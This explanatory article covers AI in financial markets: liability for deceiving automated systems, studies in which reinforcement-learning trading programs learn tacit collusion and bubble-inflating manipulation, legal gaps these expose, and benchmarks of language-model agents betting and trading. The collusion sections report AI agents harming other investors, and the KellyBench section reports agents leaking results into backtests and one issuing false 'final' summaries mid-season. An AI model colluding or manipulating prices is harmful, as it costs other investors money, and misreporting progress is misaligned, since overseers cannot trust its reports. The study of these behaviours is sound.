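An English judgment of October 2025 dealt with the opposite problem, a claimant whose own system may have accepted false information. Denmark's tax authority had paid about 12.1 billion kroner (£1.4 billion) in tax refunds and alleged that the refund claims were fraudulent (Judiciary of England and Wales' *Skatteforvaltningen (Danish Customs Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners Press Summary* (2025)). The High Court dismissed the authority's misrepresentation claims, finding that no representations had been made or relied on, according to LexisNexis' *English High Court (Commercial Court) dismisses SKAT's cum‑ex refund misrepresentation claims* (2025).

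Mondaq's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* concludes that a firm can sue someone who deceives its automated system, but must show that the system was built to rely on the information in question being true. As in the Singapore case, the court looks for the human state of mind in the system's design. If someone had planted false news to trick K1, its owner would have had to prove that K1 was designed to depend on such news. This would be difficult with a learned model if nobody could tell which articles had influenced an order. A firm that cannot explain its system may therefore be unable to recover money from people who deceive it, even though it may keep a windfall from other people's mistakes.

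The Taskforce expects existing contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) to cover most cases, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Its 2026 statement concentrates on tort and proposes no special rules for AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm the system causes while acting autonomously. However, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. A customer whose trading agent loses money because of a defect would therefore probably have a better claim against the company that built the agent for trading than against the one that trained the underlying model.

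## Trading programs that learn to collude

In the Singapore case, a programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoins, so the judges could ask what that programmer had known. With reinforcement learning, a program finds its own strategy, which may be one that would be illegal for people to agree on. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which simple trading programs earned more than they would have by competing, at other investors' expense. The programs could not send each other messages, nobody had told them to cooperate, and each adjusted its orders based only on its own profits.

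### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Suppose an asset is normally worth $100, but two traders know that this one is worth $112. Each share they buy raises the price by 1 cent. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises to $108 and each trader earns $4 a share, or $1,600. This is the competitive outcome, because neither trader can earn more by changing only its own order.

A cartel would buy less. In the study's formulas, the order of each of n informed traders is

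competition: (true value − normal value) ÷ ((n + 1) × price impact per share)

cartel: (true value − normal value) ÷ (2n × price impact per share)

When two traders act as a cartel, each buys 300 shares. The price then rises only to $106, and each trader earns $1,800. But either trader can earn more by cheating. If one buys 450 shares while the other still buys 300, it earns $2,025 and the other's profit drops to $1,350.

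Dou and colleagues measure collusion as the profit above the competitive level, divided by the gap between cartel and competitive profit. Zero means full competition and one means a perfect cartel.

| Each trader buys | Price | Profit per trader | Collusion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 shares | $108 | $1,600 | 0 |
| 350 shares | $107 | $1,750 | 0.75 |
| 300 shares | $106 | $1,800 | 1 |

The measure can make a modest gain look large. At 0.75, the traders get three quarters of the extra profit a cartel could earn them, but their total profit is only 9% higher than it would be if they competed.

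### The simulated market

The simulation extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period, participants trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, much like an option on its last day. In the main experiments, two informed traders know exactly what the asset will be worth.

Noise traders buy and sell at random, for example because they need cash. Information-insensitive investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below the asset's normal value and selling when it is above. They could be pension funds that want protection against losses, or small investors who trade on price charts. A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders but cannot tell which are which. It sets a price that keeps its own position small and is reasonably close to the asset's true value.

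Each informed trader is a Q-learning program, which keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. There are 3,100 possible situations and 15 order sizes, so the table has 46,500 scores. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

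Here α is the weight on the latest experience, normally 0.01, and ρ is the weight on future profits, normally 0.95. Suppose the old score is 30,000, the trade earns 1,000 and the best score in the next situation is 32,000. The latest experience is then worth 1,000 + 0.95 × 32,000 = 31,400, and the score rises by 1% of the 1,400 difference, to 30,014.

At first the program chooses its orders at random. It gradually picks the order with the highest score more often, until it stops choosing at random. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

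### Punishing a rival that trades too much

When there was little random trading and the information-insensitive investors traded a lot, the collusion measure averaged about 0.75. In such a market, the price shows roughly how much the informed traders bought. If both programs in the example normally buy 350 shares, a price well above $107 means one of them has bought more.

The programs learned to place small orders after a moderate price movement and large orders after a strong one. A program that traded too much in one period therefore faced a more aggressive rival in the next, and both earned less. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Edward Green and Robert Porter described it for human competitors in 1984.

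To check that this was happening, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected random order to the market after training. When the order was 0.25% of a program's average order, the programs on average did not react. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led both programs to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, with a weaker reaction one period later. The researchers also forced one program to place a larger order than usual. That program earned more in that period at the other's expense, but then both traded aggressively and lost profit.

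Removing the previous price from the programs' tables left the programs unable to react to each other's orders, and the collusion measure fell to zero. This is the best evidence that the collusion depended on those reactions.

The programs learned this without any understanding of punishment. Early in training, when the rival's orders were random, large orders earned the most. Once both programs regularly placed large orders, these became less profitable and their scores fell. The programs still made occasional random choices, and through these they found that small orders did better after a moderate price movement. Two small orders produce another moderate movement, so the same situation recurred and the scores for small orders kept rising. After a strong price movement, large orders still had the highest score.

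### Avoiding large orders after bad luck

When much of the trading is random, the price reveals little about what a rival did, so price-trigger strategies stop working. The programs still earned more than traders who competed would, because they had drawn the wrong conclusions from unlucky results.

Suppose each program in the example buys 400 shares and noise traders buy 1,000. The price rises to $118 and each program loses $2,400. Each program then lowers its score for large orders and rarely places one again, so the score stays too low. If the noise traders sell 1,000 shares instead, the price falls to $98 and each program earns $5,600. The score for large orders is then too high, but each program keeps placing them until the average result brings the score down.

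Each program corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. This affects large orders most because they have the biggest losses. With orders of 300 shares, the same bad luck would cost each program only $1,200. Both programs end up trading cautiously, which happens to keep the price low for both.

Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence". When they forced one program to place a larger order in the noisy market, it earned more and its rival did not react, but the program went back to its small order in the next period.

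The same bias appeared whenever information-insensitive investors traded little, no matter how small the random orders were. In that case, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, so random orders dominate the price.

### Who loses, and what happens to prices

The table shows average profits per period in the simulation's own units. The market maker roughly broke even in every case.

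| Information-insensitive trading | Random trading | Each program | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | +54 | −108 | About 0 |
| High | High | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| High | Very high | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Low | Moderate | +0.54 | About 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur even without collusion, because the programs know the asset's value and the other investors do not. In the first row, the programs would have earned about 49 each by competing. They earned about 10% more by colluding, so collusion accounts for about 10 of the 108 that the other investors lost.

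Collusion also makes prices less accurate. In the $112 example, the price is $107 instead of $108, so the error grows from $4 to $5. The study measures how informative prices are by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of random ones. Cutting every informed order from 400 shares to 350 reduces this ratio by 23%. Liquidity fell too, meaning that a random order left the market maker with a larger unwanted position. In a 2024 version of the study, Dou and colleagues point out the paradox that the price-trigger strategy works only if prices are informative, but makes them less so.

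Collusion generally weakened as the number of trading programs rose from two to nine, in both the low-noise and high-noise markets. Giving future profits less weight also reduced collusion in the low-noise market, where the threat of later punishment matters, but made little difference in the high-noise one.

### Whether this could happen in a real market

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period per second during American stock market hours, that would take from three to more than 8,000 years. In workshop comments that share the study's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang asks whether anyone really trains a trading program for that long. Market conditions also change, so there may never be enough data from any one kind of market.

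Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. This answers the point about time, but two firms that train separately have not trained against each other's programs. A price-trigger strategy that works against a copy of the same program may fail against a rival that responds differently to high prices. The bias against large orders is more likely to persist in a real market because it doesn't depend on what the rival does.

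Q-learning is also much simpler than the best current methods. Dou and colleagues found that giving the programs more information, such as a longer price history, made price-trigger collusion stronger. The bias against large orders, by contrast, could be easier to remove. In the $112 example, a better program facing a rival that buys 350 shares would buy 425 and earn $1,806 instead of $1,750. The rival's profit would fall to about $1,488, but the program would face no punishment in a noisy market.

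In a March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how advanced their own learning should be. The programs often settled on less advanced learning, although any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. But real trading firms hire people to look for such gains, and new firms can enter real markets, which they could not do in the simulation.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, argues that experiments on programs are more realistic than experiments on people, who may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory. Programs have no such awareness, but a simulated market can still differ from a real one in ways that change what they learn.

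There is little evidence from real financial markets. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, said that high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input, but his remark does not establish how common this is. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so the technique is in use. The simulations show that programs can learn to collude without communicating, but not that they are doing so in any real market.

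### Programs that create bubbles

The programs described so far react to the last price. In a second study, the same three researchers gave their programs a planning module, which estimates how today's trades will affect later opportunities. They also added positive-feedback investors, who buy what has recently risen and sell what has fallen.

Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. The planning programs buy heavily, and the price climbs to $113. Feedback investors see the rise and buy too, which pushes the price to $118. The programs sell to them, and the price falls to $110. Anyone who bought at $118 loses $8 a share.

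Inflating a bubble together and then selling is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) describes two obstacles. Once a large bubble exists, each program gains by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a program that stopped cooperating. In the simulations, the programs overcame both obstacles with a more complicated set of price triggers. When feedback trading was strong, they learned to buy together and then sell together.

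Colluding programs that hold back make prices respond too little to news, while planning programs make them respond too much. Goldstein describes the second phase as a crash-like reversal.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which do not learn from millions of trades in one market. Language models have colluded to fix prices in a simulated business, but in the European Central Bank's simulation of investors withdrawing their money, they coordinated less closely than Q-learning programs. Planning programs could still exploit language-model agents, which in simulated markets tend to expect recent price movements to continue, as feedback investors do.

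### Harm without an offense

Existing law may not cover this kind of behavior. The argument runs as follows.

1. Competition law punishes collusion only if firms have agreed on it.
2. The law on market manipulation often requires intent.
3. Trading programs can collude or manipulate prices although nobody has agreed to or intended anything.
4. Investors can therefore lose money without anyone having committed an offense.

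In the United States, collusion is generally illegal only if the firms have made an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms that behave alike do not break this law if each has made its own decision, even if each expects the others to follow. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair competition without proving an agreement, but courts have been reluctant to let it punish firms that acted independently.

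European law is slightly broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without a formal agreement. These still require some direct or indirect contact, and firms are allowed to adapt to what they see their rivals do. Article 102 forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, which several firms can hold jointly without an agreement. To use it, a regulator would have to show that the trading firms dominate a market and that placing smaller orders is an abuse.

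Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and the study describes none. He is right about the ordinary meaning, which is close to the legal one. But people who sell to the programs are worse off whatever the behavior is called. In the $112 example, they lose $3,500 instead of $3,200. Joseph Harrington, an economist whom Dou and colleagues cite, has asked whether the law should instead define collusion as keeping prices high through rewards and punishments. That definition would cover the price-trigger strategy but not the bias against large orders, which involves no punishment.

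Market manipulation law mostly requires proof of intent in the United States but not in the EU. The main US ban on manipulating share prices by trading applies to people who trade to get others to buy or sell. The general rule against securities fraud requires intent or, according to the appeals courts, recklessness. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades that are likely to give misleading signals or that keep a price at an artificial level. A regulator can impose a fine without proving intent, although the EU requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases.

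This European rule could well apply to a program that inflates a price and then sells to the investors it has attracted. It fits the cautious programs poorly, because buying 350 shares instead of 400 is still a genuine purchase and the law does not require traders to use everything they know.

Whether a firm can claim that nobody intended anything depends on what it knew. If its own tests showed that a program creates bubbles and then sells to the investors who follow, and it used the program anyway, it would struggle to deny intent or at least recklessness. But a firm that discovers its program punishes aggressive rivals still has not agreed on anything with them, so it could knowingly profit from learned collusion without breaking the Sherman Act.

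Competition lawyers use the term hub-and-spoke conspiracy for competitors coordinating through a common supplier, and Dou and colleagues suggest that trading firms with similar underlying models can produce a similar effect. If the firms chose the same program because they understood that it would stop them from competing, a court could treat that understanding as an agreement, but it probably could not find one if they merely bought the same popular product.

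### What regulators could do

Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent. But it is hard to decide what to prohibit instead. A regulator cannot order traders to buy 400 shares rather than 350, because it doesn't know what information they have, and a single informed trader may lawfully buy less to keep the price low.

A narrower rule could prohibit programs that punish rivals. The experiments suggest that a regulator could test for this by running the program in a simulated market, placing an unusually large rival order, and checking whether the program trades more aggressively afterwards. The regulator would need access to the program, and the test would not detect the bias against large orders. It could also produce false alarms, because a program may have good reasons to trade more after a sharp price movement.

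Limiting what programs can remember would also hinder collusion through price triggers, as the experiment without the previous price showed. But many legitimate strategies use past prices, and Dou and colleagues warn that restricting memory or complexity could worsen the bias against large orders, which leads to the other kind of collusion.

In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that collusion becomes easier when a few firms control the technology or the data and when their algorithms are alike. Making it easier for new firms to get data and enter the market is probably the best remedy, because adding competitors reduced both kinds of collusion in the simulations. This remedy also doesn't require a regulator to prove an agreement or intent.

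## Tests of whether language models can make money

Dou and colleagues gave their trading programs the true value of the asset. A language-model agent in a real market has to estimate that value, and it makes money only if its estimate is more accurate than the market price. In most public tests so far, the agents have lost money or done worse than a simple rule such as betting on every favorite. The tests are too short to prove that any agent has skill, but they show several ways agents lose money.

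### A simulated football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) simulates the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, English football's top division. Each agent starts with a bankroll scaled to £100,000 and works through 120 matchdays. On each matchday, it sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds from shortly before kickoff, places its bets, learns the results and receives new statistics. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

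The agents get match results going back to 1993, betting odds from 2002 and player statistics from 2008. They can write and run Python programs to build forecasting models, but they have no internet access. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, and one run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000. The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor without an edge loses about 5 pence per pound staked.

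Each of five models played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 |

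Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost the whole bankroll. The models' training data extended past the end of the season, so the models could have memorized some results. Grady and colleagues told the agents to bet only by fixed rules and threatened to wipe out their bankrolls if they didn't. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but it followed its statistical model anyway. Any hidden use of memorized results should have raised the returns, so it cannot explain the losses.

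The main cause was poor forecasting. On the bets they placed, all five models' probabilities were less accurate on average than those implied by the odds. Most agents had tested their strategies on past seasons and often found a profit, which then disappeared. In seven runs, the agent had accidentally let match results leak into its own backtest or forecasts. Choosing test days at random can also make a strategy look better than it is. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports that this substantially inflated the scores of futures-trading agents in 26 of 28 runs. Testing in chronological order inflated scores less. Random test days probably inflate scores because a model trained on Monday and Wednesday has already learned a lot about Tuesday.

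The agents had particular trouble with newly promoted teams. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so the agents had no Premier League results for it, and their models wrongly estimated large edges on its matches. One GLM-5 agent noticed this on the first matchday and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for handling promoted teams.

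### Knowing the Kelly criterion and using it

KellyBench rewards agents for the growth of the logarithm of their bankroll, which is what the Kelly criterion maximizes. Nearly every model discussed the criterion in its reasoning. But in nine runs the agent bet without a principled rule for sizing its stakes, and in seven it wrote code to calculate the Kelly stake but never used it.

Kimi K2.5 provided the most expensive example. It wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but its betting program never ran the function because the model repeatedly formatted its commands incorrectly. The run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, 98% of the remaining bankroll, on Burnley against Luton. At even odds, the Kelly criterion gives a stake that large only when the chance of winning is 99%.

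Running the formula correctly would not have been enough, because the agents' forecasts were worse than the odds. Log loss, a measure of forecasting error, makes it possible to estimate how much full Kelly stakes would have lost. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For someone who stakes the full Kelly amount at fair odds,

growth per bet = log loss of the odds − log loss of the bettor

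GPT-5.4's log loss was 0.016 higher than that of the odds. Over 115 bets, full Kelly staking would therefore have multiplied its bankroll by about e^(−1.84), or 0.16, a loss of 84%. This estimate is rough because it treats the probabilities implied by the odds as fair prices, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 lost only 7.9% because it staked far less than the Kelly formula prescribes. In one run, it concluded that it had no edge and placed penny bets for the rest of the season. This was the closest any agent came to following the formula, which sets the stake at zero when there is no edge.

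Most agents were much slower to react to their losses. Another GLM-5 agent critiqued its own strategy three times, each time correctly faulting its fixed 25% chance of a draw and its overestimate of home advantage, but fixed neither. One Kimi agent wrote six "final" summaries of the season while matches were still being played. Agents that kept updating their strategies lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that never did. Part of this difference must come from the models themselves, since most of the agents that adapted ran on the two strongest ones.

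### How far the agents were from a good strategy

One season's profit depends heavily on luck, so Grady and colleagues also graded the strategies directly. People with experience at professional betting funds helped them write a 52-point rubric with 45 criteria. For example, an agent gets no points for ignoring the Kelly criterion, one for staking the full Kelly amount and two for staking a fraction of it. It gets another point for treating promoted teams separately, and one more if it accounts for the possibility that a strategy chosen from many looks good by chance.

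Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5% of the points. GPT-5.4 scored 22.3%, GLM-5 17.3%, Kimi K2.5 12.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8.8%. About 55% of the runs with five points or fewer went bankrupt, compared with about 8% of those with 11 to 18 points. The rubric awards points for careful staking, so some of this relationship results from the scoring method.

When Grady and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the rubric, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss shrank to 0.7% over three runs. Giving it more than 30 research papers on sports betting did not help, nor did running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. The model could therefore build a much better strategy when told what a good one included, but it did not work this out from the papers.

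For comparison, Grady and colleagues ran the Dixon–Coles model, a statistical method from 1997 that estimates each team's strength and gives more weight to recent matches. It lost 15.4%. In their results, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better and the other three language models lost more, although they write in one place that Dixon–Coles outperformed all five.

Two people also took part, each with a week to build a model. One, who had two years' experience of modeling football, designed about 260 statistical features, such as measures of a team's form, kept fewer than ten, and made 5.1% on 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. The experienced modeler's strategy scored 73.1% on the rubric, so it was clearly more sophisticated than the agents' strategies. The profit is much weaker evidence, because the modeler's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money on those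 bets.

### The 2026 World Cup

A model cannot have memorized the result of a match that has not been played. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About 24 hours before each match, every model searched the web, estimated the chances of a win for either team or a draw, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money.

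Ding and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probability of each outcome and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning and 25% each to a draw and a defeat, and the team wins, the score is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. The last row of the table gives the score of the betting market's probabilities and the result of betting $100 on the market's favorite in every match.

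| Forecaster | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

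No model was more accurate than the market, although the gap between the market and the two best models is too small to matter over 104 matches. All four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Their probabilities for a win by the first-named team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, so the models had found little information that wasn't already in the odds.

The models' returns differed because of how they bet. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the market's favorite 58% of the time, and those bets lost 24%. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident, whereas Grok staked more when it was more confident and almost always backed the favorite. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market lost money for every model, but their table shows a 33% gain for Grok. That gain came from only five bets, so it is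 weak evidence either way.

The profits don't show that Grok, or the rule of backing favorites, has an edge. Favorites won more often in this tournament than the odds implied. If someone makes 104 equal bets at fair odds on teams with a 60% chance of winning, luck alone typically moves the return by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so a 10% return is not unusual. Ding and colleagues settled bets on the 32 knockout matches at the bookmakers' opening odds, which a real bettor might no longer have been able to get a day before the match.

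### Trading contests with live prices

In October 2025, the startup Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models traded with real money and without human intervention, and the results were public, according to the Chinese news article *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (新浪网, 2026).

Together the six models lost about $16,800, or 28% of the money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports losses of $6,267 for ChatGPT, $5,671 for Gemini, $4,531 for Grok and $3,081 for Claude Sonnet. Two Chinese models made a profit, $2,232 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and $489 for DeepSeek. Both had roughly doubled their money by October 27 and then lost most of the gain, so the results would have been very different if the contest had closed then.

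Trading fees hurt the models that traded often. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, about 17% of its starting capital, and would have made almost $3,900 without them. Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades. But fees account for less than a quarter of Gemini's loss, and Claude lost 31% of its money with only 38 trades, so the trades themselves must often have been bad.

Nof1 then ran four more contests with eight models trading American technology shares, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor. In each contest, every model got $10,000 and traded for two weeks. Nof1 told the models to trade defensively in one contest and to use high leverage in another. It told them how their rivals were doing in a third and gave them a variety of trading signals in the fourth. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. Grok 4.20 had the best result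 in the contest that included information about rivals. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418.

Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said that the models mistimed trades, chose the wrong position sizes and traded too often. He admitted that the first contest was intentionally difficult, because language models handle columns of numbers poorly and were given nothing else. Nof1 sells a system that helps ordinary investors build trading agents, so it benefits if people believe that models need additional software. Still, the size of the losses supports Azhang's description of how models trade without it.

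The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a trading contest, described in *Testing AI in the Real World*, in which ten models each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded currencies, precious metals and the S&P 500 index for six weeks. The school does not say whether the money was real. Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Kimi and ByteDance's Seed also did well, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude and MiniMax had substantial losses. The school names Qwen as the most profitable model in one passage of its announcement and Kimi in another.

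DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades in Hong Kong, while Grok made about 200. Higher leverage did not bring higher returns. DeepSeek and Gemini used a lot of leverage, and their portfolios fell further along the way.

In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave agents $10,000 of simulated money to trade American shares and funds at live prices from November 19, 2025 to January 9, 2026. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained about 4.3%. The researchers attribute the weak results of GPT-5 and Claude to a tendency to repeat the market's consensus and to lose focus when there is too much news.

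This explanation may be right, but the results don't require an explanation. DeepSeek gained 5% in the first Alpha Arena contest and 14% in Jiang and colleagues' test, then finished last in Hong Kong. Kimi K2.5 lost almost 90% in KellyBench but was among the best in Hong Kong. The markets, instructions and in some cases versions of the models differed, so a model's place in one of these rankings is not a good basis for choosing a trading agent.

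### Where the agents' returns came from

Wang's study of November 2026 tested agents over longer periods in simulated trading and found none with a significant alpha. Each agent had $100,000 and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large American companies. After every fifth trading day, the agent received prices, indicators and news headlines and placed its orders. The simulation carried out the orders at the next opening price and included trading costs.

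The six models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and three versions of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5). The table shows their average results when Wang hid the company names and dates. The equal-weight portfolio holds all 56 shares in equal amounts, and the trend-following rule is the one based on moving averages.

| | January 2 to November 11, 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
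| Best model | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
| Worst model | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal-weight portfolio | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

The agents' large cash holdings limited their losses in 2022 but reduced their gains in 2026, when every model trailed the S&P 500 fund. In a typical run, exposure to the market and to broad investment styles, such as buying recent winners, accounted for 78% of the return. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%.

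Cash could also have helped in 2020 if the agents had held it at the right time, but they sold shares during the crash and then missed much of the rebound. They had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked on February 19, 14% at its lowest point on March 23, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

Wang also looked at the 9,101 individual purchases and sales, which provide far more data than yearly returns. Wang compared each share with the S&P 500 fund over the five days after the trade, and counted the trade as good if a purchased share did better or a sold share did worse. Half of the trades were good. The average result was −0.10%, with a 95% range from −0.30% to 0.09%, so an average edge of more than about 0.1% per trade is unlikely. The trades were about as good as trades in random companies from the same industry on the same day.

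The agents preferred shares with good news, but the price had already moved by the time they could buy. In a separate experiment, Wang removed the headlines given to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash or replaced them with headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change measurably reduced their returns. An agent may therefore explain a news story well and still earn nothing from it.

The agents were better at following simple instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the share of its money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. No such rule improved its choice of stocks. Wang concludes that people who build trading agents should supply the edge themselves, for example from their own data, and use the language model to carry out the plan. KellyBench suggests caution about that last step, since an agent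 may follow a simple cash rule reliably but fail to apply a stake formula over a long season.

Wang's 56 companies are today's largest, which inflates the returns of any strategy that simply held them in 2020. None of Wang's agents could search the web, run programs or remember much from one decision to the next, and none used the largest models available. The results are therefore strong evidence about simple agents that read public news, but weaker evidence about systems with better tools or private information.

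### How many years it takes to rule out luck

Suppose a trader beats the market by an average of a percentage points a year, and that this advantage has an annual volatility of s. After T years, the uncertainty in the measured average (its standard error) is s ÷ √T. By the usual standard, luck becomes an unlikely explanation when the average is at least two standard errors above zero, which takes

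T = (2s ÷ a)² years

A trader who beats the market by 10 points a year with a volatility of 20% would need (2 × 20 ÷ 10)² = 16 years to pass the test. With a volatility of 10%, the same advantage would take 4 years to show. Even then, a trader with exactly this much skill would pass only half the time. An 80% chance of passing would take about twice as long.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest advantage each trading test could have detected in a single agent. The table assumes a volatility of 20%.

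| Test | Length | Yearly advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| One Alpha Arena contest | 2 weeks | 204 points |
| HKU Business School | 6 weeks | 118 points |
| Jiang and colleagues | 7 weeks | 109 points |
| Wang, 2026 only | 217 trading days | 43 points |
| Wang, all three periods | 721 trading days | 24 points |

Very few professional investors beat the market by even 10 points a year for long. Wang's cash-heavy agents had less volatile results, so they needed a lead of only about 14 points in a single year to show skill. The cryptocurrency accounts in Alpha Arena were much more volatile than assumed in the table, so their results are even less informative about skill.

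DeepSeek beat the S&P 500 fund by about 10 points in Jiang and colleagues' seven-week test, but this could have been luck. At a volatility of 20%, the standard error over seven weeks is more than 7 points. If six agents without any skill had traded independently, the chance that at least one of them did this well would have been over 40%. Other trials have also been short. Of the ten studies in Xu and colleagues' review that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

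To tell skill from luck in sports betting, the number of bets matters more than the number of years. At even odds, it takes about 1,600 equal bets to tell a 5% edge from no edge, or more than four Premier League seasons with a bet on every match. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets per season. Its five runs all bet on the same matches, so they provide less evidence than five different seasons would. When Grady and colleagues reshuffled the daily results of Claude Opus 4.6, about a third of the simulated seasons made a profit, even though the model lost money on average.

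Repeated runs help separate one agent's luck from the model's usual behavior. On average, two of Wang's runs with the same model and market ended 5.2 points apart, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Very large groups of agents, such as the two fleets that traded customers' money for six months, provide much more of this evidence, but all the agents in a group trade through the same rise or fall in the market.

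Short tests are better at revealing losses, particularly when the cause is visible. If each of the 32 later Alpha Arena results had been an independent coin toss, the chance of six or fewer profits would have been about 1 in 3,700. Many of the models traded the same stocks during the same weeks, so the results were not independent and the true odds are less extreme. But frequent trading always costs money and may bring no gain, so bad luck is a poor explanation for most of the losses.

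### Newer models and secret strategies

None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest public models in December 2026. The most recent models tested were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the World Cup test, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in Wang's study.

Some of KellyBench's findings are probably out of date. Newer models are much less likely to send the same broken command 50 times, as one Kimi agent did, or to announce that a season has ended when it hasn't. They may also come up with more of the rubric's methods on their own. Opus 4.6 almost broke even when given the rubric, so a current model could plausibly make a profit on the same season. But that result would be hard to interpret, because newer models may know more about the 2023–24 season. Grady and colleagues plan to switch to live matches when models start to do well.

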